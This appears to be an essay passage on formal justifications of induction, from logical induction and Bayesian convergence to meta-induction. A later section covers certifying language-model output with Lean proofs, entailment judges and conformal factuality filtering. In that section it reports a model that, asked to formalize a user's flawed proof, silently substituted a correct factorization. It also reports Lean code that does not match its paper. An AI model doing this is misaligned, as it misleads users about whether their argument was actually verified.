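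Under Löb's theorem, the man could trust his judgement about the 8:10 train only if he was already justified in believing that it leaves then. If he instead has the market's kind of trust in his later beliefs, he doesn't need a view yet about when the train leaves. He can expect that if he becomes 95% confident after reading the timetable, the train probably does leave at 8:10.

However, the theorem applies to a sequence of sentences in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sentence on a particular day. And if the expected value of Ind shrinks to zero, so do both sides, and the theorem doesn't bound the ratio between them.

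### What it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To check one set of prices, it has to consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved, and a hundred unrelated sentences have about 10³⁰ assignments. It also can't select the questions worth working on.

Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantees would apply only in the limit. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, it is still a logical inductor. The correction comes eventually, but the criterion doesn't limit how late it can be.

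The guarantees also depend on which traders we allow. If we gave traders less time, the algorithm could run faster but would miss more patterns. For every computable logical inductor, Putnam's diagonal argument gives a slower trader that exploits it. Let χ_n be true exactly if its price on day n is below 50 cents. The slower trader runs the market's algorithm in advance to find that price. If it is below 50 cents, the trader buys a share, which will pay $1. Otherwise it sells one, which will pay nothing. Each bet gains at least 50 cents, and if the trader waits for the deductive process to settle one bet before making the next, it never risks more than 50 cents. Continuity doesn't prevent this, because a trader that already knows the price can place a fixed order. So the guarantees cover only traders that have too little time to work out the market's prices in advance.

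### Is an unexploitable reasoner justified?

A traditional argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. This standard is too strict for mathematical claims. Someone who knows that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can win money from a person who gives "8,633 is prime" a probability of 0.4, but that estimate was reasonable. Logical induction allows for this by counting only patterns that a trader with limited time could find and keep using. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that their criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about logic, and the number of sensible properties that follow from it is good evidence for this.

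The slower trader seems to be a weaker objection than Putnam's proof was to Carnap. A woman who ran the market and found that the price of χ_n is 49.9 cents could conclude that χ_n is true. Her belief would be better justified than a probability of 0.499, but it would rest on a calculation that the market could not complete before setting its price. Justification depends on the reasons available to a reasoner, so the price can be reasonable for someone who has had no more time than the market had.

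But being unexploitable is not enough for justification. Suppose a man's beliefs follow a logical inductor's prices, except that on day 23 he becomes certain that 8,633 is prime because of a coin toss. His beliefs still meet the criterion, and would even if he did this every day of his life, as long as the sequence continued correctly after his death. The criterion therefore can't rule out any belief that a person actually holds. Exploitation in this sense also requires infinitely many days, so it can't be what makes the man's belief unreasonable on day 23.

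A defender could respond by choosing one algorithm and calling a belief justified if it matches that algorithm's price on the day the belief is held. This would make the coin toss unjustified, but it would bring back Carnap's problem of choosing among rules. The early prices depend on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. If we add reports about emeralds to the list of theorems, a trader that bets on green and one that bets on grue can have identical records until t. Their places in the list then determine which has more influence on the price of "the next emerald is green", and the criterion allows either to come first.

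If we count only unexploitability as justification, logical induction suggests that a reasoner can accept a formal theory of its own justification, which is a slightly surprising answer to Putnam's question. The proof that no polynomial-time trader exploits the algorithm seems elementary enough to carry out in Peano arithmetic. If so, the claim is a theorem, and the market's own price for it approaches $1. This wouldn't violate Gödel's second theorem, because the claim doesn't imply that arithmetic is consistent. The market would be unexploitable even if its axioms were inconsistent. If a contradiction ever joined the list of theorems, no assignment of truth values would fit the list from that day on, so no trader could make unlimited gains.

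## What can formal rules justify if none is universal?

Logical induction gives guarantees only in the limit and does not settle what the early probabilities should be. Some defenders of formal rules leave the choice of prior to the individual. Others claim only that their rules do nearly as well as the best method available. A third group thinks evidence and neutrality can fix the prior.

### Justification relative to a prior

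Sterkenburg calls the first position the "Bayesian establishment view". It requires a person's degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability and to change by *conditionalization*: if she learns e, her new probability for h is the one she previously gave h on the supposition that e. It doesn't require any particular prior, so the rules justify her conclusions only relative to the prior she starts with, which they don't justify.

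Colin Howson defended this position in *Hume's Problem* (2000), treating Bayesianism as a kind of logic with its own soundness and completeness theorems. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), Simon Huttegger also takes the justification of induction to be conditional, but unlike Howson, he considers conditionalization a core principle.

One argument for obeying the rules of probability appeals to accuracy. Suppose a man gives both "it will rain" and "it won't rain" a probability of 0.6. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, his total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If he had given each 0.5, his total would have been 0.50, which is more accurate in either case. Groves reviews this kind of argument and several others, and concludes that nobody has yet established that degrees of belief must obey these rules to be rational, or that obeying them is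 enough to make them rational.

Following the rules of probability doesn't seem to be enough to justify a prediction. Suppose twenty patients take a new drug, and a man assumes for no reason that exactly ten will recover, with every possible order equally likely. The first eight all recover. On his assumption, only two of the remaining twelve will recover, so he gives the ninth patient a probability of 1/6. Carnap's rule with λ = 2 gives 9/10. The man has followed the rules of probability, but eight recoveries out of eight don't make it reasonable to expect the ninth patient to stay ill.

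The conditional view therefore doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. It is compatible with computability, since people can choose computable priors, at least in simple languages. It also avoids Putnam's Gödelian argument if any reasons people have for their priors lie outside the system.

According to Sterkenburg, de Canson's *Bayesianism and the inferential solution to Hume's problem* (2025) criticizes both the historical pedigree of conditional justification and its success. The drug example gives one reason to doubt its success. Hume asked why we should expect the future to resemble the past, and the conditional answer is that we should if our prior already leads us to expect it. A defender can correctly reply that deductive logic doesn't justify its premises either. But someone who validly deduces a conclusion from baseless premises isn't justified in believing it, and it is hard to see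 why a conclusion drawn from a baseless prior should be any better justified.

### Nearly as good as the best method

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz offers a justification that doesn't depend on a prior. His *meta-induction* weights other prediction methods by their past success. Like Reichenbach, he aims to show that a method is optimal without assuming that the world is regular. The main results come from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

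Suppose N methods each predict the next outcome with a number between 0 and 1, for T rounds. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as its distance from the actual outcome. The loss has to be *convex*, which means that the average of several predictions never loses more than they lose on average. The meta-inductivist proceeds as follows:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict the weighted average of the methods' predictions.
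3. After seeing the outcome, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η (eta) is a small positive number.

To see how well this works, we can follow the total weight, which starts at N. Let L be the meta-inductivist's total loss and L* that of the best method. At the end, the best method alone has weight e^(−ηL*), so the total is at least that large. But in a round where the meta-inductivist loses ℓ, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the total weight gets multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Over T rounds, this gives

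e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and therefore

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

| Methods (N) | Rounds (T) | Largest possible excess loss | Excess per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 33.9 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 83.1 | 0.083 |

The bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the weights. It grows with the number of rounds, unlike the −log w(i) bound for Solomonoff's mixture, but the excess per round shrinks towards zero.

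Nearly matching the best available method achieves little if every available method is bad. Suppose the ten methods are Carnap's rule with ten different finite values of λ, all above zero, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. If loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, each method loses between 500 and 503 in 1,000 rounds. The meta-inductivist does too, because it averages their predictions, which are all close to 1/2. Someone who always predicts 1/2 without looking at the data loses exactly 500, and someone who notices the simple alternation and predicts it soon stops losing anything.

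Meta-induction over finitely many computable methods is itself computable (apart from rounding), so Putnam's proof still applies even if we add a method that expects alternation. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this only by being uncomputable, and even for that mixture we get only a bound on its loss. Sterkenburg points out that we can't guarantee that an aggregating method will converge to the correct predictions on every sequence where some method in its pool does.

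Meta-induction does much better on self-justification, since anyone can check the proof and be justified in believing the bound. Schurz then argues that ordinary inductive methods have so far outperformed their rivals, so a meta-inductivist has good reason to rely on them now. The argument isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical.

But the argument doesn't favor green over grue. Like the two traders in logical induction, a green method and a grue method have identical records until t, so the bound provides no reason to weight the methods differently. If they start with equal weights, the meta-inductivist gives the first emerald examined after t an even chance of being green.

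### Neutral probabilities

Objective Bayesians think there is much less freedom in choosing probabilities. Jon Williamson's version, which he set out in *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010), has three requirements. Degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, they must fit the evidence about physical chances, and they must otherwise be as neutral as possible between the basic possibilities. We can measure neutrality by *entropy*,

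H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ... + p_k log p_k),

which is largest when all k possibilities are equally probable. The rule is to consider all the probabilities that fit the evidence and choose those with the highest entropy, or close to it.

For example, suppose a ball in an urn is red, green or blue. With no further evidence, each colour gets 1/3. If we learn that the chance of red is 0.6, green and blue get 0.2 each. If we learn only that the chance of red is between 0.6 and 0.8, the rule gives red 0.6, because that is the value in that range closest to 1/3.

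Without evidence, this rule gives every state-description equal weight, and Carnap had rejected equal weights because they make learning impossible. Objective Bayesians can answer that we use a hundred blue balls to estimate the chance of blue, rather than conditionalizing on them. If that chance were below 0.97, a hundred blue balls in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. If we therefore rule out chances below 0.97, the most neutral remaining probability that the next ball is blue is 0.97.

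This explains how learning is possible, but it adds two assumptions. One is the cut-off of one in twenty. With a cut-off of one in a hundred, the answer would be about 0.955. The other is that each ball has the same chance of being blue. If we assume that each emerald has a fixed chance of being green, then after a hundred green emeralds, the next one has a 0.97 probability of being green. If we assume instead that each has a fixed chance of being *grue*, an emerald first examined after t has a 0.97 probability of being blue.

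The usual objection to objective Bayesianism is that neutral probabilities depend on the language. For someone whose only colour words are "red" and "not red", the neutral probability of red is 1/2, but it is 1/3 for someone who distinguishes red, green and blue. A defender can reply that our vocabulary already reflects evidence, since people tend to keep words that help them describe and predict things. That is plausible for words like "green", but it makes the justification depend on a vocabulary's past success, and "grue" would have been just as successful so far.

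With finitely many possibilities and simple constraints, a computer can calculate the most neutral probabilities to any precision. The earlier limit still applies in a language that includes arithmetic, where no computable prior gives every theorem probability 1. Objective Bayesianism therefore gives definite answers to small problems, provided someone has already chosen the possibilities and decided which chances stay the same.

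### Certain of success

Subjective Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. They appeal to a theorem Paul Lévy published in 1937. Like Gaifman and Snir's result, it implies that a Bayesian is certain that her probabilities for ordinary hypotheses about an endless sequence will converge to the truth as she observes more outcomes.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that such theorems are a liability because they make a kind of arrogance rationally mandatory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). For example, a woman considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, a fair coin produces all the outcomes. On the second, before each toss there is an even chance that someone permanently replaces the coin with a machine that writes only 0s. She wants to know whether the sequence of outcomes will eventually consist only of 0s.

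| What she has observed | Her probability for "eventually only 0s" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Ten outcomes, the last of them a 1 | 0.001 |
| Then eleven 0s | 0.57 |
| Then nine more 0s | 0.999 |
| Then a 1 | Less than 0.000000001 |

Another long run of 0s would raise her probability, and another 1 would lower it. If this went on forever, the hypothesis would be false, but her probability for it would keep rising above 1/2. By Lévy's theorem, she is certain that this won't happen.

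Belot thinks she should be less confident because failure is typical in a topological sense. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if, whatever she has observed so far, some further observations would rule out every sequence in the set. One such set contains the sequences on which her probability stays below 1/2 after position 100, since a long enough run of 0s would rule them out. Another contains those on which it stays at 1/2 or above after position 100, since a later 1 would rule them out. Every other position gives two such sets in the same way, and every sequence on which she succeeds belongs to one of these sets. Topologists call a set *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and they treat meagre sets as negligible. The set of sequences on which she succeeds is therefore negligible in this sense, although she gives it probability 1.

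However, it isn't clear why topology should guide her beliefs. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences in which the proportion of 1s approaches 1/2 also form a meagre set. Someone who expected what is topologically typical would therefore expect the proportion of heads from a fair coin never to settle at 1/2. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues call the conditions behind Belot's criticism self-defeating because they require extreme prior opinions about such frequencies. Huttegger argued in 2015 that topology and probability have different subjects, and that we have no reason to expect general principles connecting them in the way Belot needs. These replies seem right. Belot has shown that the woman can describe many sequences on which she would fail, but he hasn't shown that she has evidence that one of them will occur.

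Others have changed the theory of probability. Weatherson (2015) argues that Belot's objection works against Bayesians who use precise probabilities but doesn't neatly extend to those who use imprecise ones. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, proposed giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. If we keep the rule only for finitely many events, a reasoner can be less than certain of success. But this appears to conflict with computability. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) proves that no finitely additive probability measure is computable, presumably meaning measures that are not also countably additive.

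Zaffora Blando stays within standard Bayesianism and asks how common the problem is. Suppose a reasoner gives every finite series of outcomes a positive probability. If she is estimating a quantity that finite data can determine to any desired precision, such as a temperature whose binary digits arrive one at a time, her estimates converge to the true value on *every* sequence, so her certainty that they will converge is hardly arrogant. But Zaffora Blando proves that every sufficiently complex class of questions contains some for which convergence to the truth is topologically atypical.

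### Which sequences lead to the truth?

*Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) identifies the sequences on which a reasoner with a computable prior succeeds, which Lévy's theorem does not do. The paper uses *algorithmic randomness*, which makes precise the idea that a sequence is a typical result of the process a prior describes. For a fair coin, no sequence can have every property that has probability 1, because for any given sequence, the property of being different from it has probability 1. A random sequence must instead have every such property on a limited list that algorithms can specify, such as the proportion of heads approaching 1/2.

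For certain classes of questions, a reasoner's estimates converge to the truth on exactly the random sequences. There are also known conditions under which an algorithm can calculate how much evidence is enough to bring an estimate within a given distance of the truth. This improves on most of the limit results so far, which leave open how long success may take.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, use these results to answer sceptical arguments against convergence theorems. The example of the woman with the coin and the machine shows how such an answer could work. For her probability to keep rising above 1/2, the sequence must contain infinitely many runs of 0s that are each longer than everything before them. A fair coin has probability 0 of producing such a sequence, and the machine can't produce one because it never writes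 another 1. So on her view of the process, the sequences that would mislead her are irregular in a way she can describe.

But what counts as random depends on the prior. The alternating sequence is random relative to any computable prior that gives it positive probability, but not relative to Carnap's λ = 2 prior, which gives it probability 0. A reasoner who weights all state-descriptions equally, and so never learns, can also appeal to Lévy's theorem. In an infinite world she always gives "all the balls are blue" probability 0, but she is certain that it is false, so she expects no failure. Expecting to succeed therefore doesn't distinguish a good prior from hers.

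It also doesn't ensure that different people will agree. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, study when the next-outcome predictions of two computable priors converge, and use this convergence to characterize standard kinds of randomness. Ann treated every outcome as a fair coin toss, while Bob gave half his weight to "all 0s". They disagree about whether "all 0s" is random, and their predictions will never converge, however many 0s they see. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, suggests that people who agree about which sequences are random have compatible beliefs about the uniformity of nature. That seems a good description of what they share, which is an inductive assumption.

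### Logic as a means to an end

Huber argues in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* that *every* logic is justified only as a means to some cognitive end. We can't ask whether a rule is justified until we have said what we want it to do.

His main example is the rule "if every F examined so far is G, infer that all Fs are G". Suppose we receive only true information, forget none of it, and eventually receive every relevant fact. If all Fs are G, no counterexample ever appears and we always draw the conclusion. If some F is not G, we eventually learn about it and never draw the conclusion again. So the rule eventually settles on every true generalization and no false one. This is a deductive proof, but it does not show that induction usually leads to true beliefs, and that is the claim Hume said we could not prove.

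Huber justifies deduction by induction. As far as we have been able to check, inferences that follow the rules of classical logic have never led from true premises to a false conclusion. By the rule for Fs and Gs, we infer that they never do. Proving that such an inference *couldn't* fail is a different end, which this argument doesn't achieve. Huber argues that the justification isn't circular, because the proof about induction and the inductive argument about deduction serve different ends.

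But his rule for induction allows any predicates, so before t it tells us to infer both that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. These can't both be true if anyone first examines an emerald after t. The rule still achieves its end, because later emeralds will refute at least one of them, but predicting the colour of the next emerald is a different end. Huber accepts this limitation for Reichenbach's straight rule, which uses the frequency observed so far to estimate the long-run frequency. If a long-run frequency exists, the rule's estimates approach it, and so do those of a rule that always adds five to the number of successes. The two rules are equally good for approaching the long-run frequency, but Huber doesn't claim they are equally good for predicting the next event.

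Huber criticizes Carnap for basing the axioms of inductive logic on intuitive judgements about rationality. On his reading, this committed Carnap to substantive truths knowable without experience, which Carnap had long denied existed. But Carnap may have been closer to Huber's own view. Groves reads Carnap's programme as treating the choice between systems of inductive logic as fundamentally practical, which would allow different systems to serve different ends.

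Huber also holds that there are no ultimate ends that anyone ought to have. This is harder to reconcile with the ordinary idea of justification. Suppose a man has recorded a football match and doesn't want to know the score. If he overhears it from a reliable commentator, he is justified in believing it, even though the belief serves none of his ends and frustrates one. His wish not to know can explain why he avoided the radio, but it doesn't affect how strongly the commentator's report supports his belief.

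## Can a formal method certify that a model's output is grounded?

The man who overheard the football score could believe it because he knew the commentator was reliable. People who read an answer from a language model usually know much less about how reliable the model is, but they can often look at the sources it cites. A claim in a model's answer is *grounded* if its stated sources support it. The sources may be web pages, a document the user supplied or, in mathematics, a proof. A grounded claim can still be false, for instance if its source is an outdated timetable.

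Few readers have time to check every source, so a certificate would help. A certificate here is a formal procedure that guarantees a stated property of the output under stated assumptions. The available methods differ greatly in what they guarantee. A proof checker guarantees that a conclusion follows from axioms. A trained judge estimates whether a document supports a claim, usually without any guarantee. Statistical filtering guarantees a limit on how often an unsupported claim gets through.

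### Checking a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write mathematical proofs. A program checks every step against fixed logical rules, and anyone who skips a step has to mark the gap with the word "sorry". A reader who trusts Lean's axioms and its checking program can accept the proof without understanding it or trusting its author.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

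Readers have to check the other results in the ordinary way, which is slow. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification.

Lean also makes it harder for a mistake in one paper to spread unnoticed to another. In ordinary mathematics, an author can cite a result without repeating its proof, but a Lean proof has to include everything it uses, down to the axioms, or list the borrowed result as an assumption.

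### The right theorem with a different proof

Lean checks code, but most people want to know whether they can rely on an English text. Someone has to translate the text into Lean, and language models increasingly do this.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of what can go wrong. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The user asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a valid proof, but the user could easily conclude that the original argument was valid too.

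Something similar happened with a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether their solutions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can, released both as a paper and in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. According to one lemma in the paper, m + 4 derivatives of one function are enough to control the first m derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker and does not verify the lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method.

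None of this refutes the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether its proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Checking the code therefore gives a mathematician an excellent reason to believe the theorem but no comparable reason to believe the paper's lemma.

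### Did the code state the right theorem?

A translator can also get the theorem itself wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the translator writes "prime" where the text has "odd". Lean will accept a valid proof about primes, and its output won't show the mistake.

Some mistakes are much harder to see. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Suppose the equation is x₁ + x₂ = n. This always has a solution (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so no such n exists. But Lean's standard function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code sets n to 0 and r to 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the statement about r.

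People can guard against this by reading the final theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, but someone has to do that reading. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement, as of 20 September, that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed that the Navier–Stokes code stated the official prize problem. Bastounis and colleagues, writing in October, do accept that the code establishes the theorem.

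Reading everything is much less practical when a model translates a whole library. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the faithfulness checks. Meta's paper described one of the books as 56% formalized, but a Lean user who examined it reported that he could not find a statement without a fatal error.

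Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could reliably produce faithful translations. A translator that had to refuse every text with a failed definition and translate the others would have to determine whether the defined numbers exist. In general, no algorithm can do this for numbers defined like the textbook's n, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

The mathematics seems right, but the requirement is very demanding. A translator could write "if there is such an n, then...", as a careful human editor might. This makes a hidden assumption visible without settling whether it is true.

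A more basic obstacle is that a program can compare Lean code only with another formal record of what the author meant, and that record would also be a translation that someone has to check. Eventually a person has to read the formal statement and judge whether it expresses the intended claim. That judgement can be well justified even though Lean can't supply it.

### Judging whether a source supports a claim

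Most answers people want from language models can't be proved, so researchers often split an answer into separate claims and check whether a document supports each one. The FActScore benchmark does this for short biographies. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the source.

Researchers have compared two kinds of automatic judge. One is an entailment model, a fairly small model trained to tell whether one text supports another. The other is a larger language model that scores how likely each claim is to be correct. The entailment models did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

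One entailment judge compares the claim with each sentence of the source, and accepts the claim if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. This method is easy to understand, but it can miss support that comes from several sentences together. If one sentence gives a novelist's birth date as 1 January 1950 and another gives her thirtieth birthday as the date her first book was published, the source supports "her first book appeared in 1980", although neither sentence does alone.

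A judge's approval can also mean very different things in different settings. Suppose a judge approves 95% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported ones.

| Supported claims, out of 1,000 | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims approved | Share of approved claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. How far a reader can trust its approval also depends on how often the model makes unsupported claims, and that rate varies with the model and the subject.

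Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If each of twenty claims independently has a 97% chance of being supported, there is only about a 54% chance that all twenty are.

### Working out the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turn imperfect scores of this kind into a guarantee about whole answers. Their method deletes the claims that the scores suggest are least reliable. They set the threshold for deletion from past cases, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

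One of their scores measures consistency. They ask the model the same question five more times and count how often each claim reappears. The guarantee works with any score, so the example below, an answer about Abraham Lincoln, uses invented scores.

| Claim | Score | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| He was the sixteenth US president | 0.97 | Yes |
| He led the country during the Civil War | 0.91 | Yes |
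| He was born in Idaho | 0.64 | No |
| He worked as a lawyer | 0.58 | Yes |
| He had five children | 0.31 | No |

If we delete every claim that scores 0.64 or less, everything left is supported. No lower threshold would be enough, so we can call 0.64 the safe threshold for this answer. We also lose the true claim that Lincoln was a lawyer, because it scored lower than a false one.

Now suppose we want at most a 10% chance of leaving an unsupported claim in a new answer.

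1. Collect 99 past answers, have people label every claim, and find the safe threshold for each answer. (If every claim in an answer is supported, its safe threshold is 0.)
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.82.
3. In the new answer, delete every claim that scores 0.82 or less.

The new answer has its own safe threshold, which we don't know because nobody has labelled its claims. The method fails only if that threshold is above 0.82. If the new case resembles the old ones, and we ignore ties, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we sort all 100 thresholds by size. It is above 0.82 only if it takes one of the ten highest places, so the chance of failure is 10%.

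For n past answers and an acceptable failure rate α, we take the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding the position up to a whole number if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With 99 past answers and α = 0.01, we would take the largest number. For any lower failure rate, we would have to collect more answers or delete everything.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scores are. It would hold even if we scored the claims at random, but the threshold would probably be so high that we deleted most of the true claims too. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims.

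Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, it raised the share of answers without an unsupported claim from about 25% to 80% while keeping roughly half of the claims. For competition mathematics, deleting about a tenth of the steps raised that share by around 15 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues later found that filtering strictly enough to guarantee high factuality often left nothing useful. They therefore also report how often the non-empty answers are correct. Suppose a filter empties 60 answers out of 100 and leaves an error in 10 of the other 40. Empty answers count as error-free under the usual measure, so the filter succeeds 90% of the time, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of errors.

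### What does the 90% describe?

The conformal guarantee describes how often the whole procedure succeeds, from collecting past answers to filtering the new one. That frequency is not a degree of confirmation, and it may differ from how well the evidence supports a particular answer.

A pack of cards shows the difference. We shuffle cards numbered from 1 to 100, deal 99 of them face up, and take the 90th smallest as our threshold. Before dealing, the chance that the last card will be no higher than the threshold is 90%, by the same argument. But once the 99 cards are dealt, anyone who knows what was in the pack can work out the last card. For them, the probability is now 0 or 1, although the procedure still works in 90% of deals.

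Readers seldom know that much about a model's answer, but they often know something relevant. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people, with a success rate of 95% after filtering, and the rest are about obscure people, with a success rate of 70%. The overall rate is 90%, as guaranteed. But someone who asks about an obscure person should expect 70%. Using the 90% figure for that question would ignore relevant evidence, which Carnap's rules for applying inductive logic don't allow.

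In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that, after ordinary conformal filtering, answers were substantially less likely to be correct if their subjects probably appeared less often in the model's training text. No method can give an exact and useful guarantee for every individual case without strong assumptions about the data. Cherian and colleagues instead provide guarantees for groups specified in advance, such as questions about one area of medicine.

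They also let the guaranteed success rate vary from answer to answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee let them keep almost all of it. Across similar prompts, when the guaranteed rate is between 70% and 80%, about that share of answers should be free of errors. A patient may not want to act on an answer that has a 63% chance of being right, but she is better off knowing the figure.

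### What the guarantee takes for granted

*Exchangeability* makes precise the condition that new cases resemble old ones. It means that swapping any two cases, including the new one, doesn't change the probabilities. Carnap used the same symmetry as a rule for choosing a prior, but here it is an assumption about the questions people will ask and how well the model will answer them.

The guarantee rests on the inductive assumption that new cases will be of the same kind as the calibration cases. This assumption is more modest than a full prior, but it can easily be false. People may start asking about a new drug, or the company may replace the model. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was not robust when the test cases differed from the calibration cases, or when the researchers added distractors. As with green and grue, the past cases alone can't settle whether the next one will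 be of the same kind.

The guarantee also depends on the standard of support used to label the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto note that it holds for any definition of entailment, whether experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker give the verdicts. In their tests, they labelled each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted factual and subjective claims as supported. A claim such as "She was a wonderful writer" could therefore survive filtering without any evidence.

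They did their own labelling because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-5-nano, as their labeller after comparing its verdicts with human ones. If such a labeller approves claims that merely sound like the source, the method will still guarantee that at least 90% of answers contain only claims the labeller would approve, but the source may not support those claims.

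The proof shows how often a filter will meet a standard that someone has already applied to similar cases. This is useful to anyone who accepts the standard, but it doesn't establish that the sources support the claims in any deeper sense.

### A diagonal argument about language models

Some researchers argue that no language model can be free of *hallucinations*, or plausible but false statements. The best-known argument resembles Putnam's 1963 proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider any list of models that an algorithm can produce and a list of all possible questions. They define the correct answer to the first question so that it differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question so that it differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

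We can compute the correct answers by running each model on its assigned question and choosing a different answer. If we assign infinitely many questions to each model instead of one, every model makes infinitely many mistakes. More training doesn't help, since the list of models can include each model at every stage of its training.

Putnam used the same strategy against Carnap. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) is even closer to Putnam's argument, since it considers models that assign probabilities to many answers and rules out each model's most probable answer.

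The result can look stronger than it is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that an algorithm can list all computable models because the set of them is countable. But an algorithm can't list every countable set. None can list exactly the computable models that always give an answer, just as none can list exactly the computable patterns.

The argument does work for all models that run within a fixed kind of time limit, such as n³ steps for a question of n characters. An algorithm can list these models by cutting off any program that runs too long, as the logical induction algorithm does with its traders. But the correct answers then take more time to compute than some models on the list are allowed, and a slower model could give every correct answer.

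*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a single choice of correct answers can make every model in its class fail on infinitely many questions. If the class contains every computable model, no program can answer every question correctly. As the title suggests, these failures may matter little in practice. For example, a model's infinitely many mistakes could all be on questions more than a million words long, which users might never ask.

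More importantly for certification, the theorem is about answering every question correctly, and grounding requires much less. A program that replies to every question by quoting the first sentence of its source is always grounded, even if it is rarely helpful. Another program could search for Lean proofs and print only theorems whose proofs Lean accepts. Everything it printed would have a proof, though it would never print every mathematical truth.

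Under Xu and colleagues' theorem, these programs count as failures because they don't answer every question correctly. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* likewise treats refusing to answer as failing to complete the task. That standard is reasonable for a system that is supposed to know everything, but someone who says "I don't know" has not made an unjustified claim.

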